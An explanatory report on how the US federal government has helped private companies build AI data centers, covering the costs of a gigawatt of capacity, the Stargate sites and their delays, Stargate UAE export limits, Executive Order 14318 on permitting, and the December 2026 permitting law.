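# How governments help private companies build AI data centers, and whether it speeds up AI

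## How an AI data center gets built, and where a government can help

An AI data center is a group of buildings filled with computers that train and run AI systems. In the United States, private companies build and own most of the large ones. Since January 2025, the federal government has helped them, with the aim of getting more computing capacity sooner. It hosted the White House announcement of Stargate, a $500 billion plan by the AI developer OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. In July 2025, it issued an order to speed up permits. It has also lent money, offered land and steered foreign investment toward American sites.

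AI developers need that capacity, usually called compute, because they train each generation of models with far more calculation than the last. The compute used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Running the models also takes compute, and tasks that involve long reasoning or many steps take much more than a simple question.

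### What a gigawatt contains and costs

Builders measure a data center by the electric power it draws, because power limits how many chips can run there. They measure the largest sites in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, equal to the output of a large nuclear power plant, according to Quartz (2026).

Most of that power goes into racks, metal cabinets a little over two meters tall. One current rack holds 72 of Nvidia's AI chips and draws about 142 kilowatts, compared with five to ten for a rack in an older data center. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) priced a 200-megawatt campus of such racks at $8.2 billion. A one-gigawatt campus, five times that size, would hold roughly 5,900 racks and 420,000 chips and cost about $41 billion: $28 billion for the computers and the network between them, $11 billion for the buildings and $2 billion for power infrastructure.

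*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that the broker Bernstein estimated $35 billion per gigawatt, while Nvidia has cited $50–60 billion. Bernstein suspected that Nvidia was assuming later, more expensive chips. Estimates also differ because some count all the power a site uses and others count only the power that reaches the computers. Cooling and other overheads take about a sixth of the power at Van Nieuwerburgh's campus, so his figure works out to about $49 billion per gigawatt that reaches the computers. Epoch AI's estimate on that basis is $44 billion. These are all estimates for typical sites, and $40–50 billion is a reasonable working range.

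Chips differ in speed, so analysts often measure a site's compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, should reach about one million H100-equivalents at its full capacity of 1.2 GW. The world had about 20 million at the end of 2025.

### Who takes part

One data center project can involve many companies. At the Stargate campus in Saline Township, Michigan, the developer Related Digital is putting up the buildings, Oracle will own the computers inside them, and OpenAI will use those computers, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). The utility DTE Energy will supply the electricity, and the chips will probably come from Nvidia.

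In these arrangements, the developer, or a fund that buys the buildings, is the landlord. A cloud company takes a long lease, and the AI company rents computing from the cloud company. The biggest technology companies, known as hyperscalers (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and, by most counts, Oracle), also build and own campuses. But these five have committed $662 billion to leases that have not yet begun, according to the rating agency Moody's, cited in Fortune (2026).

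Banks, private credit funds and bond investors supply the debt. They care more about the leases than the buildings, because a tenant with a strong credit rating gives them years of rent to lend against. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that an AI company without such a rating in effect relies on the cloud company's rating.

### From site to operation

Developers choose sites mainly for access to power. Distance from users hardly matters, because a model takes far longer to generate an answer than the network takes to send it across the country. Developers therefore favor places like Texas that have plentiful natural gas and lighter regulation.

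The developer then needs local land-use approval, building permits, and air-quality permits for the campus's generators. Under the federal Clean Air Act, a site that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year faces a much more demanding permitting process, and gigawatt-scale diesel generators could pass that limit within hours. Neighbors can also stop a project at this stage. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth $98 billion.

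Meanwhile, the developer asks the utility for a grid connection. In a process called interconnection, engineers study whether the grid can carry the load and what new equipment it would need. The Information reported that the Texas grid operator could supply only eight buildings at Abilene without new transmission lines, though Oracle's Larry Ellison had talked of twenty. Utilities increasingly want money up front so they don't end up paying for lines to a campus that never opens.

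Companies this rich once had little need for debt. The five hyperscalers spent about $97 billion on capital projects in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the total for 2026 to pass $800 billion and, for the first time, to exceed the cash from their operations. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, also predicts a shift from cash to debt, with private credit playing a fast-growing part.

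Construction itself is quick. At the Stargate site in Milam County, Texas, crews began clearing land in September 2025, had started small sections of foundation by early January and were roofing the first building by late March. Based on the sites so far, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026) puts the median time from land clearing to a full gigawatt at two to two and a half years. In its tracking, Epoch AI assumes that fitting out a roofed building with racks, cooling and cables typically takes about 150 days.

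The chips are installed last and cost the most. In a model by Epoch AI, a gigawatt of computers costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, with the purchase price spread over the equipment's working life. Electricity is only about $0.6 billion of that, on the model's assumptions about prices and usage. Nearly all the rest is the cost of chips and buildings, which is the same whether or not the chips run. If a finished campus full of chips waits a month for power, it therefore wastes roughly as much as it would spend on electricity in a year, so builders will pay a great deal to avoid the delay.

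### Where the waiting comes from

In April 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, compiled figures on the main delays. The table shows these figures and one from *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026), which cites research by the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

| What a project waits for | How long | Source |
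|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Up to 5–10 years in many places | IEA |
| New US power plant, from connection request to operation | Median of 5 years for plants that opened in 2025 | Osmonbekov |
| Gas turbine | About 5 years | IEA |
| Transformer, which changes the voltage of incoming power | 2–3 years on average | IEA |
| High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in bulk | Shortage until at least late 2027 | IEA |
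| Advanced packaging, the last step in making a chip | A limit on supply in 2025 | IEA |

These waits overlap, so the longest one sets the opening date, and shortening the others does not make the data center open sooner. At most sites, the longest wait is for power. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Osmonbekov that she expects 50 to 60% of projects to take longer than the one to two years that companies hope for.

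Developers can finish a gigawatt of data center capacity in two and a half years partly because some generate their own power instead of relying on the grid. At least three of the seven Stargate sites will burn gas in their own power plants. A plant that serves only a data center needs spare generators, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that such sites must install 30 to 70% more generating capacity than they use. Their owners also have to wait for turbines, and the IEA doubts that on-site gas is reliably faster at scale. Only about a fifth of the on-site gas projects it tracks in the United States had begun clearing land or building. Epoch AI's median also makes construction look faster than it is, because it leaves out the years spent waiting for a connection before land clearing and excludes projects that never found power.

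Developers will never build much of what they ask to connect to the grid, but engineers must still study the requests. In Texas, requests from large users, about three-quarters of them data centers, rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 GW. Grid operators have started to demand larger deposits and proof of readiness, which could shorten the wait for serious projects before any new power lines are built.

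Chip supply limits how much AI computing capacity can be added worldwide. According to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI*, analysts estimate that current production of high-bandwidth memory can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year worldwide through 2027. A new chip factory takes about two years to start up. If memory is the main constraint in a given year, faster grid connections in Texas will change where the chips go but have little effect on how many there are.

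### Four roles for a government

A government can help at several of these stages while leaving the project in private hands. The cheapest way is to bring developers, investors, utilities and foreign governments together early on, when a project consists of a site and some promises. Officials can also lend the plan their prestige. This may help a company find partners, but it doesn't supply equipment such as electrical transformers.

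A government can help with financing at the debt stage. It can lend money itself, promise to repay the lender if the borrower does not (a loan guarantee), or offer tax breaks, as at least 37 US states had done for data centers by late 2025. Cheaper financing makes little difference to a campus that banks are already competing to fund. It may make more difference to the power plants and equipment factories that data centers have to wait for.

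A government can also commit to buying computing from a data center, or electricity from a new power plant, before it is built. This is called an offtake agreement. The government pays only once the site operates, but the developer can show the contract to a lender before then to help get a loan. A developer with Microsoft as a tenant hardly needs this help, but it could determine whether a developer gets a loan when the tenant is a young AI company or the power source is an untried reactor.

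A government that fast-tracks regulation can help at the permitting and power stages. Agencies can shorten environmental reviews, open federal land, and rewrite the rules on who connects to the grid and how soon. These steps cost the government little and target some of the longest waits in the table. But counties, states and utilities make many of the decisions that delay a campus, and federal agencies can't remove a five-year wait for a turbine.

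A government can do little at the chip stage in the short term, whichever role it takes. A factory takes two years, so public money committed at the end of 2026 would not ease the memory shortage before the end of 2028.

All of this is facilitation, because the company still owns the data center and decides what runs on it. Even a private campus on federal land with a federal loan counts. In a direct state effort, the government would fund, own and direct the project, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. A direct effort would start from a small base. Private owners held most of the 500 large AI computing systems that Epoch AI surveyed, according to ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* The government would also need the same turbines and memory as everyone else, although it can order suppliers to serve it first.

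### Counting what the help adds

Economists use the term "additionality" for the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the help. Suppose a faster permit lets a company open a one-gigawatt site in 2028 instead of 2029. The permit adds one year's use of one gigawatt, but no capacity after that, because the site would have been open by 2029 anyway. If the company would otherwise have given up, the help adds the whole site. If the site would have opened in 2028 anyway, the help adds nothing, regardless of its cost.

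A year can still matter because the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that pace held, a site that matched the record in 2028 would have less than a third of the record capacity a year later.

Nobody can observe the site that would have opened in 2029 without government help, and forecasts of opening dates are uncertain. For Milam County, past projects pointed to completion around the start of 2028, but Epoch AI forecast the end of 2028 to allow for delays. That difference is as large as the gain in the example. One company dropping a plan also doesn't necessarily mean less capacity gets built. When OpenAI dropped a planned expansion at Abilene, Microsoft took up an adjacent 900-megawatt project with the same builder. Finally, a helped site's opening date doesn't show whether its chips would otherwise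 have been used somewhere else.

This raises two questions. How much compute exists, or will exist sooner, because governments helped private companies build data centers? And does this support bring about transformative AI sooner than a direct state effort would? Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The answer to the second question depends on the first, and on what a government could have built with the same chips, power and time.

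## The January 2025 Stargate announcement and what was built after it

President Trump announced Stargate at the White House on January 21, 2025, the day after his inauguration. The leaders of its three main companies joined him: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank and Larry Ellison of Oracle. Almost two years later, their promises can be checked against the data centers that have opened.

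### What the companies promised and what the White House added

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes a new company that intended to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. All the capacity would serve OpenAI. The first investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi. SoftBank was responsible for financing and OpenAI for operations. SoftBank's Masayoshi Son was chairman. Nvidia, Microsoft and the chip designer Arm joined as technology partners.

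The statement did not specify capacity in gigawatts or name any location except Texas, and the partners had not yet finalized their agreements.

On the day Stargate was announced, the federal government contributed only publicity and an endorsement. OpenAI's statement mentions no federal loan, purchase, land or permit. *OpenAI, SoftBank, and Oracle launch Stargate* (AIN.UA, 2025) reported that a White House post promised 100,000 American jobs "almost immediately" and that Trump called Stargate the largest AI infrastructure project in history. *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. 'Stargate' datacenters* (Goldman, 2025) reported that supporters also presented it as a public–private partnership that would push projects past regulatory hurdles.

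### Abilene was already under construction

OpenAI correctly said in its statement that building was "currently underway" in Texas. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a record based on satellite images, company statements and regulatory filings, dates the first land clearing to the end of May 2024, almost eight months before the announcement.

Even earlier, in 2022, the site already had a 200-megawatt substation connecting it to the high-voltage grid. The owners expanded the substation in 2024. It could supply the first two buildings, so they didn't have to wait for a grid connection after Stargate was announced. The substation may have been there so early because some of the companies at Abilene had previously worked mainly in cryptocurrency mining, which also needs a lot of power.

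### From an idle joint venture to seven sites

The joint venture itself started slowly. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* reported that the venture apparently had no contracts for new buildings more than half a year after the White House event. Ellison had told analysts in March that he had not yet signed any. By the summer, sources had told the Wall Street Journal that the venture planned just one small data center by the end of the year.

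Meanwhile, OpenAI and Oracle kept building at Abilene without SoftBank. In July 2025, they agreed to develop up to 4.5 GW of additional data center capacity in a deal worth more than $300 billion over five years. This deal was also outside the joint venture, but OpenAI called the data centers "Stargate sites." From then on, Stargate was in practice a brand name for OpenAI's building program, regardless of who paid for each campus.

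On September 23, 2025, the companies announced five more sites at a press event in Abilene, where Senator Ted Cruz also spoke. Oracle would help build three: Shackelford County in Texas, Doña Ana County in New Mexico, and a Midwestern site that OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Oracle announce Stargate data center site in Wisconsin* later identified as Port Washington. SoftBank would help develop the other two, in Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio. The companies said these sites and an expansion at Abilene brought the total to nearly 7 GW and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. They promised to reach 10 GW and $500 billion by the end of 2025.

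Those totals included data centers that were planned but not yet built. Epoch AI estimates that three days after the event, only one building at Abilene was fully operational, with computers drawing about 0.1 GW.

The plans kept changing. Saline Township in Michigan became the seventh site. OpenAI gave up the Abilene expansion, which would have brought the campus to 2.1 GW, and moved that capacity to other locations. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus from SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy in August 2026. That campus, in Portsmouth, Ohio, involves Japanese money and federal land and is a separate case.

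### What is running in late 2026

Abilene is the only site running. The table combines the companies' announcements with Epoch AI's figures, including its site records *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin*, *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* and *OpenAI Stargate Lordstown*. Except where noted, capacities include all the power a site uses, such as for cooling.

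| Site | Land clearing or construction began | What the companies announced | Operating at latest record | Projected full capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | 1.2 GW by mid-2026 | 1.2 GW (estimate) | 1.2 GW, November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | August 2025 | 1.4 GW for computers alone; first building in late 2026 | 0 | 2.0 GW, November 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Late 2025 | Part of the Oracle deal | 0 | 2.2 GW, late 2028 |
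| Milam County, Texas | September 2025 | 1.5 GW together with Lordstown by March 2027 | 0 | 1.2 GW, December 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | January 2026 | Part of the Oracle deal | 0 | 1.3 GW, December 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | December 2025 | Not in the September 2025 list | 0 | 1.4 GW, December 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | October 2025 | 1.5 GW together with Milam County by March 2027 | 0 | About 0.3 GW, March 2027 |

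Abilene therefore has about an eighth of the 9.6 GW planned across the seven sites. Its share of the planned compute is smaller, about 6%, because the later sites should get faster chips. Even so, Epoch AI ranks it second among the world's data centers by compute, behind SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis.

In mid-April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the Abilene site was running at 0.6 GW, counting four of its eight buildings as operational. Oracle then posted that 200 megawatts were running, which implied two operational buildings and about 0.3 GW with cooling included. Epoch AI halved its estimate. Buildings 3 and 4 had looked finished from above in March but probably did not start running until late May.

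The evidence for six of the eight buildings is now firmer. On September 10, Oracle's Clay Magouyrk told investors that the company had delivered them, with 618 megawatts of computers, or about 0.9 GW of total power. The dates for the last two buildings are still estimates. Epoch AI noted that Building 8 looked in March 2026 roughly as Building 3 had the previous September, so it added the seven months Building 3 had needed from that point. This assumes that Building 3 started in April. With the corrected date of late May, the same method gives late November for Building 8, a few weeks later than the recorded date of November 1.

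Abilene will have missed its mid-2026 target by only a few months. The delay looks much longer in Milam County. OpenAI said in September 2025 that Milam and Lordstown could reach a combined 1.5 GW within 18 months, or by March 2027, but Epoch AI does not expect Milam's 1.2 GW until the end of 2028, 21 months later. At Shackelford, the developer Vantage promised to hand over the first building in late 2026, but the date in state filings is February 2027, and Epoch AI adds six months for installing and testing the equipment.

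Local concerns about energy use have raised the cost of Oracle's $165 billion project in New Mexico, according to *Oracle's New Mexico data center reportedly hits cost overruns* (Hess, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that OpenAI has been looking for sites of just 20 to 30 megawatts to cover its immediate needs while the gigawatt projects lag.

The estimated cost of the seven sites also falls short of $500 billion. Epoch AI's estimates for the six outside New Mexico total $196 billion. Adding the full $165 billion for New Mexico gives about $360 billion, nearly all of it for capacity that is not yet running. Abilene accounts for $31 billion.

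### How an announcement could lead to building

Each party to a data center project wants the others to commit first. The lender wants to see a lease, the tenant wants to know when power will be available, and the utility wants a deposit before it orders equipment. A public launch can break this deadlock if it convinces each of them that the others will go ahead. Outside companies also learn whom to contact. In its statement, OpenAI invited companies in power, land, construction and equipment to get in touch, and ten days later it published formal requests for land and power and for engineering firms.

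The president's presence could also help by signaling that the White House wants the project to succeed. A lender who believes this may expect fewer delays from federal agencies and charge less interest, and an official handling a permit may deal with it sooner. But an endorsement is a weak signal because a president can praise any number of projects without risking money, whereas a government that lends to a project can lose what it lent. An endorsement also has less influence on county boards and state regulators, who don't work for the president.

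Finally, a national announcement can make states compete. OpenAI's request drew more than 300 proposals from 30 states. With so many options, a company can pick sites where power is available soonest, and states may offer faster permits or lower taxes to win. Choosing a site with earlier power can let a data center open sooner, but a tax break that just moves a campus from Ohio to Texas doesn't increase national capacity.

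A simpler explanation for this construction is that companies renamed existing plans and politicians shared the credit.

### What the dates show

The Abilene site had land, power and construction crews before the Stargate announcement, and there is no sign that work sped up afterward. Epoch AI estimates that Buildings 3 and 4 took about 16 months from land clearing to operation, the same as Building 1.

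The September 2025 announcement also relabeled existing projects. Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture* shows that Vantage had announced its Shackelford campus in August and that construction had begun before OpenAI named it as a Stargate site. In Milam County, crews began clearing land four days after the announcement, so the planning must have started earlier. Groundbreaking ceremonies can also be misleading about when work began. *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center* (Obando, 2026) reported the groundbreaking in Michigan in June 2026, six months after satellite images showed land clearing there.

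There is a better case that the January announcement helped. Work at all six later sites began between six months and a year after it, and Goldman reports that the five sites named in September came out of the contest that OpenAI opened in January. But OpenAI needed more compute anyway and could have asked for proposals on its own, so the work might have started when it did even without the White House event.

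Two of OpenAI's competitors, SpaceXAI and Amazon, each have a data center outside Stargate whose computers draw more than 1 GW, compared with 0.8 GW at Stargate's Abilene site. Companies can therefore build at this scale without the Stargate name. The comparison is rough because Amazon can pay from its own cash or borrow on its own credit, while OpenAI relies on its partners' credit. If a presidential endorsement reassures lenders at all, it should matter most for a company like OpenAI.

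There is little evidence so far that the announcement helped. The joint venture had the president's endorsement and SoftBank's backing, but it still spent months without contracts. The Oracle deal went ahead, but Oracle did not say it had secured all the funding until November 20, 2026, after selling stock and bonds that month, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract*. By then, 22 months after the White House event, the investors who bought them could judge Oracle by its own finances.

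The endorsement also did not remove local obstacles. Lordstown banned future data centers, and residents in Michigan have fought the Saline Township campus. Texas stopped approving gas plants for data centers for two months in the fall of 2026. The Shackelford campus needed one of those approvals because its existing permit covered less than half the power it needed. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) reported that the state approved 620 gas engines for the campus on November 19, enough to generate about 2.6 GW.

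The announcement therefore most plausibly helped through the site contest, which probably gave OpenAI more sites to choose from, and sooner. It is less clear whether the country gained any capacity, since other companies, such as Microsoft at Abilene, also wanted good sites.

### Stargate in the Gulf

Builders of AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates needed the US government's permission to bring in the most advanced AI chips. In May 2025, Trump and the UAE's president attended the unveiling of a planned 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) places the campus under a new technology agreement between the two governments.

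The first gigawatt includes Stargate UAE. The Emirati AI company G42 builds the site, OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, and Nvidia supplies the chips, according to Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE*. OpenAI said it developed the project "in close coordination with the U.S. government", according to ETCentric's *OpenAI-Led Stargate UAE Is Latest in Middle East Tech Push*.

Permission to export chips affects the project more than an endorsement does. If the US government refuses it, the UAE may have the buildings and the power but not the chips. The effect on the site is therefore easy to see, but granting permission does not necessarily increase the world's total compute, because chips that go to Abu Dhabi might otherwise have gone to Texas.

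The permission also limits how fast the site can grow. Reported agreements let G42, Oracle or both acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. The first 200 megawatts would use roughly one year's allowance. A full gigawatt of current racks holds about 420,000 chips, which would take more than four years to acquire at that rate. Later chips that each draw more power would shorten this somewhat, and the US government could raise the limit. Epoch AI expects the site to reach a full gigawatt in January 2028, which would probably require a larger allowance.

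Land clearing for Stargate UAE started in June 2025, less than a month after the project was unveiled, and in October the first 200 megawatts were on schedule for 2026, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). As of November 23, 2026, Epoch AI recorded no operating capacity. It estimated that the first 200 megawatts would start operating in December, but its latest satellite image was a year old.

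The Iran war has since changed the larger plan. In September 2026, six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE was revising it (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The UAE is replacing the single ten-square-mile campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026).

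Saudi Arabia has no Stargate site in this group, but it has similar ambitions and gives the state a larger role. *Gulf data center projects move ahead despite war risks* (Al-Eqtisadiah, 2026) reports that Humain, an AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, plans more than 6 GW and is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. Humain says it remains on schedule despite the war. In both Gulf countries, state-backed companies are building the data centers and carrying much of the financial risk, whereas the US government did neither in the original Stargate.

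## Faster permits and federal land

On July 23, 2025, six months after the Stargate announcement, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, and the president signed Executive Order 14318 on permits for data centers. The order aimed to shorten the time companies spend waiting for federal agencies and to give them federal land to build on, but it provided no new money.

In the infrastructure part of the plan, officials said that environmental permitting makes it almost impossible to build AI infrastructure fast enough in the United States. They recommended that agencies exempt more data center work from environmental review, track more projects on a public schedule, consider a standard water permit for data centers and open federal land to them. Other recommendations covered a stronger grid, chip factories, training for electricians and other trades, and high-security data centers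 for the military and intelligence agencies. The recommendations were not binding, but the order instructed agencies to carry out the ones on permits and land.

### Which projects qualify

Under the White House order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, a project is a "Qualifying Project" if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electric load, if it protects national security, or if the secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

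The tests hardly matter for data centers. The order covers only those that need more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI, so they all pass the load test. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, a 100-megawatt data center would also cost about $4 billion, eight times the spending threshold.

The tests matter more for what the order calls covered components: power lines, gas pipelines, turbines, transformers, chips, networking equipment and the factories that make them. A transformer factory that draws only 20 megawatts could still qualify by costing $500 million or getting a designation. Transformers take a long time to arrive, so helping that factory might do more for data centers than helping any single campus.

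All seven US Stargate sites are large enough to qualify. The much smaller sites that OpenAI has also been seeking are not.

### What agencies have to do

The order could save time mainly on reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). This law requires a federal agency to study the environmental effects of a major action, such as leasing land or granting a permit, before taking that action. The most thorough study is called an environmental impact statement. If the action belongs to a class that normally has no significant effect, the agency can use a categorical exclusion and skip the detailed study.

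Trump gave agencies ten days to list existing exclusions that could cover qualifying projects, so that other agencies could adopt them. He also told the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, to work with agencies on new ones. An exclusion suits a substation or a short power line better than a gigawatt campus with its own gas plant. An agency that used an exclusion for such a campus might have to convince a court that projects like it normally do little environmental harm.

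Federal money can also trigger a NEPA review. Congress had already exempted loans and grants when the agency has little control over how the recipient uses them. Under the order, agencies presume that they lack such control if federal aid covers less than half of a project's cost. The government could lend $20 billion toward a $41 billion campus without reviewing the loan's environmental effects. The campus might still need a review for another reason, such as a wetland permit. A court could also reject the 50% threshold, which the president set without Congress.

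The order also uses FAST-41, a process Congress created in 2015 for large infrastructure projects. A federal council coordinates the agencies involved and publishes their schedules on an online dashboard. The council's director may add a qualifying project as a "transparency project," which lets the public follow its progress. The director must then help eligible projects become "covered projects," for which agencies follow a coordinated timetable. Public deadlines put some pressure on slow agencies, but they don't affect projects that need no federal permits.

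The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must revise air, water and toxic-waste rules that affect these projects, and look for polluted industrial sites that builders could reuse. The Army Corps of Engineers, which issues permits to fill wetlands and streams, had 180 days to decide whether data centers needed their own nationwide permit. Such a permit approves a type of work in advance, so a builder who stays within its limits doesn't need an individual one. Agencies must also consult once on how common construction work over the next ten years could affect endangered species, rather than starting again for each project.

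The order requires the Interior and Energy Departments to offer sites on their land. The Defense Department must lease land on military bases through competitions, but only when the secretary considers it useful. The Commerce Department must also arrange financial support, which could include loans and purchase contracts. Developers cannot sue agencies that fail to do these things, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

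### What Trump kept from Biden's order

The order revoked Executive Order 14141, which President Biden had signed on January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office. Biden had told the Defense and Energy Departments to find at least three sites each for data centers that could train the most advanced AI models. Private companies would compete to lease the land. They were to start building by January 1, 2026, and have the data centers fully running by the end of 2027.

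Biden's conditions required the companies to pay the full cost of construction, bring enough new clean power to match their use, and meet labor and security standards.

Trump kept offering federal land, including competitive leases on military bases, and kept the push for quicker reviews. He dropped the clean-power and labor conditions and the dates for construction and operation. He also extended the help to projects on private land, component factories, and gas and coal power.

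Dropping the clean-power condition probably made the sites more attractive to developers in a hurry, who often rely on gas. Without the dates, it is also harder to tell whether the program is late.

### What agencies have done since

The Energy Department had started looking for sites before Trump's order. In April 2025, it named 16 possible sites, mostly national laboratories and former nuclear weapons plants, and aimed to have data centers operating there by the end of 2027. In July, it picked four to go first: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

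The project that has publicly advanced furthest is at Portsmouth, a former uranium plant in Ohio that is not one of those four sites. *Powering America's AI Future*, a 2026 overview from the Department of Energy, names no other data center site on department land. The department is working at Portsmouth with SoftBank and the utility AEP Ohio on 10 GW of new power generation, and the partners have held a groundbreaking ceremony. Elsewhere on its land, the department says it is still "evaluating opportunities." The 2027 target is about a year away, so given usual construction times, a large campus on any site where building has not started would almost certainly miss it.

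The military has also offered land. In October 2025, the Air Force invited companies to propose data centers on about 3,100 acres at five bases in Arizona, California, Georgia, New Jersey and Tennessee. After such an offer, the Air Force still has to choose a developer and negotiate a lease, and the developer has to find power and a tenant.

Other agencies have made smaller changes. When the Army Corps renewed its nationwide permits in early 2026, it added data centers to the examples of commercial development covered by an existing permit, which lets a builder fill up to half an acre of wetland or stream. In September 2025, the EPA announced plans to let builders without an air permit start on the parts of a site that emit nothing. That December, it published a web page collecting its guidance on air permits for data centers, TechInformed reported. Of these changes, the EPA's plan for earlier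 construction could save the most time, because crews could put up the buildings while officials reviewed the generators.

Leasing federal land is a federal action, so it can require a NEPA review that a similar campus on private land would avoid. A developer might accept the review if the site has strong power connections or if neighbors have little say. Counties generally can't zone land that the federal government uses itself, but it is less clear how far this protects a private tenant.

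### Who needs a federal permit, and how much time a faster one saves

A private data center on private land often needs no major federal permit. It needs one if construction fills federally protected wetlands or streams, and it may need one if it harms an endangered species. Its power supply may also need federal approval if it includes an interstate gas pipeline, a nuclear reactor or a power line across federal land. The campus's own gas generators need permits under the Clean Air Act, but states usually issue them, and Congress has exempted Clean Air Act decisions from the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA).

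There doesn't seem to be a public count of how many data centers need federal approval. The Stargate sites suggest that federal approval rarely delays large campuses, since none of the known obstacles at those sites is a federal environmental review.

In 2023, Congress set a two-year limit for full environmental impact statements. For a campus that needs one and applies now, two years is therefore a better starting point for estimating how much time faster permits could save than the older average of 4.5 years. That average comes from a Council on Environmental Quality report, cited by TechInformed, which covers reviews finished between 2010 and 2018 and found that a quarter took more than six years.

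The time saved also depends on when power arrives. In this example, a full review takes 24 months and an exclusion takes two. Construction takes 30 months and can't start until the review ends. The data center opens once its buildings are finished and it has power. The table shows months from the application.

| Power available | Opening after a full review | Opening with an exclusion | Months saved |
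|---|---|---|---|
| Month 30 | Month 54 | Month 32 | 22 |
| Month 48 | Month 54 | Month 48 | 6 |
| Month 60 | Month 60 | Month 60 | 0 |

Since power is the longest wait at most sites, the lower rows are more typical. An exclusion probably brings the opening forward by zero to six months for a campus that waits for the grid, and by up to about two years for one that quickly sets up its own power supply. A campus that needs only a wetland permit might save several months by qualifying for the nationwide permit, while one that needs no federal permit saves no time directly.

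A data center could still gain indirectly if faster reviews help a pipeline, a transmission line or a transformer factory start operating sooner. These gains are harder to estimate and will take longer to appear, but they could reach many more data centers than a faster review of any one campus would.

### What federal orders cannot reach

The president can't order a county to rezone farmland or a state agency to approve gas engines, and local resistance has grown quickly. Developers canceled at least 25 US data center projects in 2025 after local opposition, more than four times as many as in 2024, according to a tally by the data service Heatmap Pro cited by PYMNTS. The projects canceled in 2025 would have had a combined capacity of at least 4.7 GW, about half of what is planned for the seven Stargate sites.

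The conflict spread further in 2026. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) reports fights in hundreds of towns over the previous year. In the outlet's polling, 71% of Americans said they would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42% a year earlier. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that data centers also featured in races and ballot measures across the country in the November midterms.

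Representative Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has said he would consider pushing for a national data center moratorium if Congress couldn't agree on federal rules. E&E News' *Heinrich releases data center energy plan* contrasts his position with that of Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, who argues that a moratorium would just push data centers to places with lower standards and less ability to resist.

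If Heinrich is right about where projects go, the 4.7 GW of cancellations overstates the national loss, because some of those developers will have built elsewhere. But moving takes time, since a developer who leaves a county may have to find another site, apply for another grid connection and start the local approvals again. With 71% of people opposed, the next county may not be any easier. For a campus on private land, a lost zoning vote can easily add more time than the entire federal order could save.

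### The permitting law of December 2026

An executive order can't change what Congress has written into law, including who can sue over a permit and what a court can do about it. Congress has now changed both through the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which Trump signed on December 3, 2026 (The White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026).

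Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced the bill, S. 5653, on September 30. The Senate passed an amended version 62 to 33 on November 19, putting the text into an existing House bill, H.R. 2347. The House approved it 249 to 176 on December 1. CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026) reports that 46 Democrats voted for it and 165 against. A year earlier, the House had passed the SPEED Act, a bill focused on NEPA, 221 to 196.

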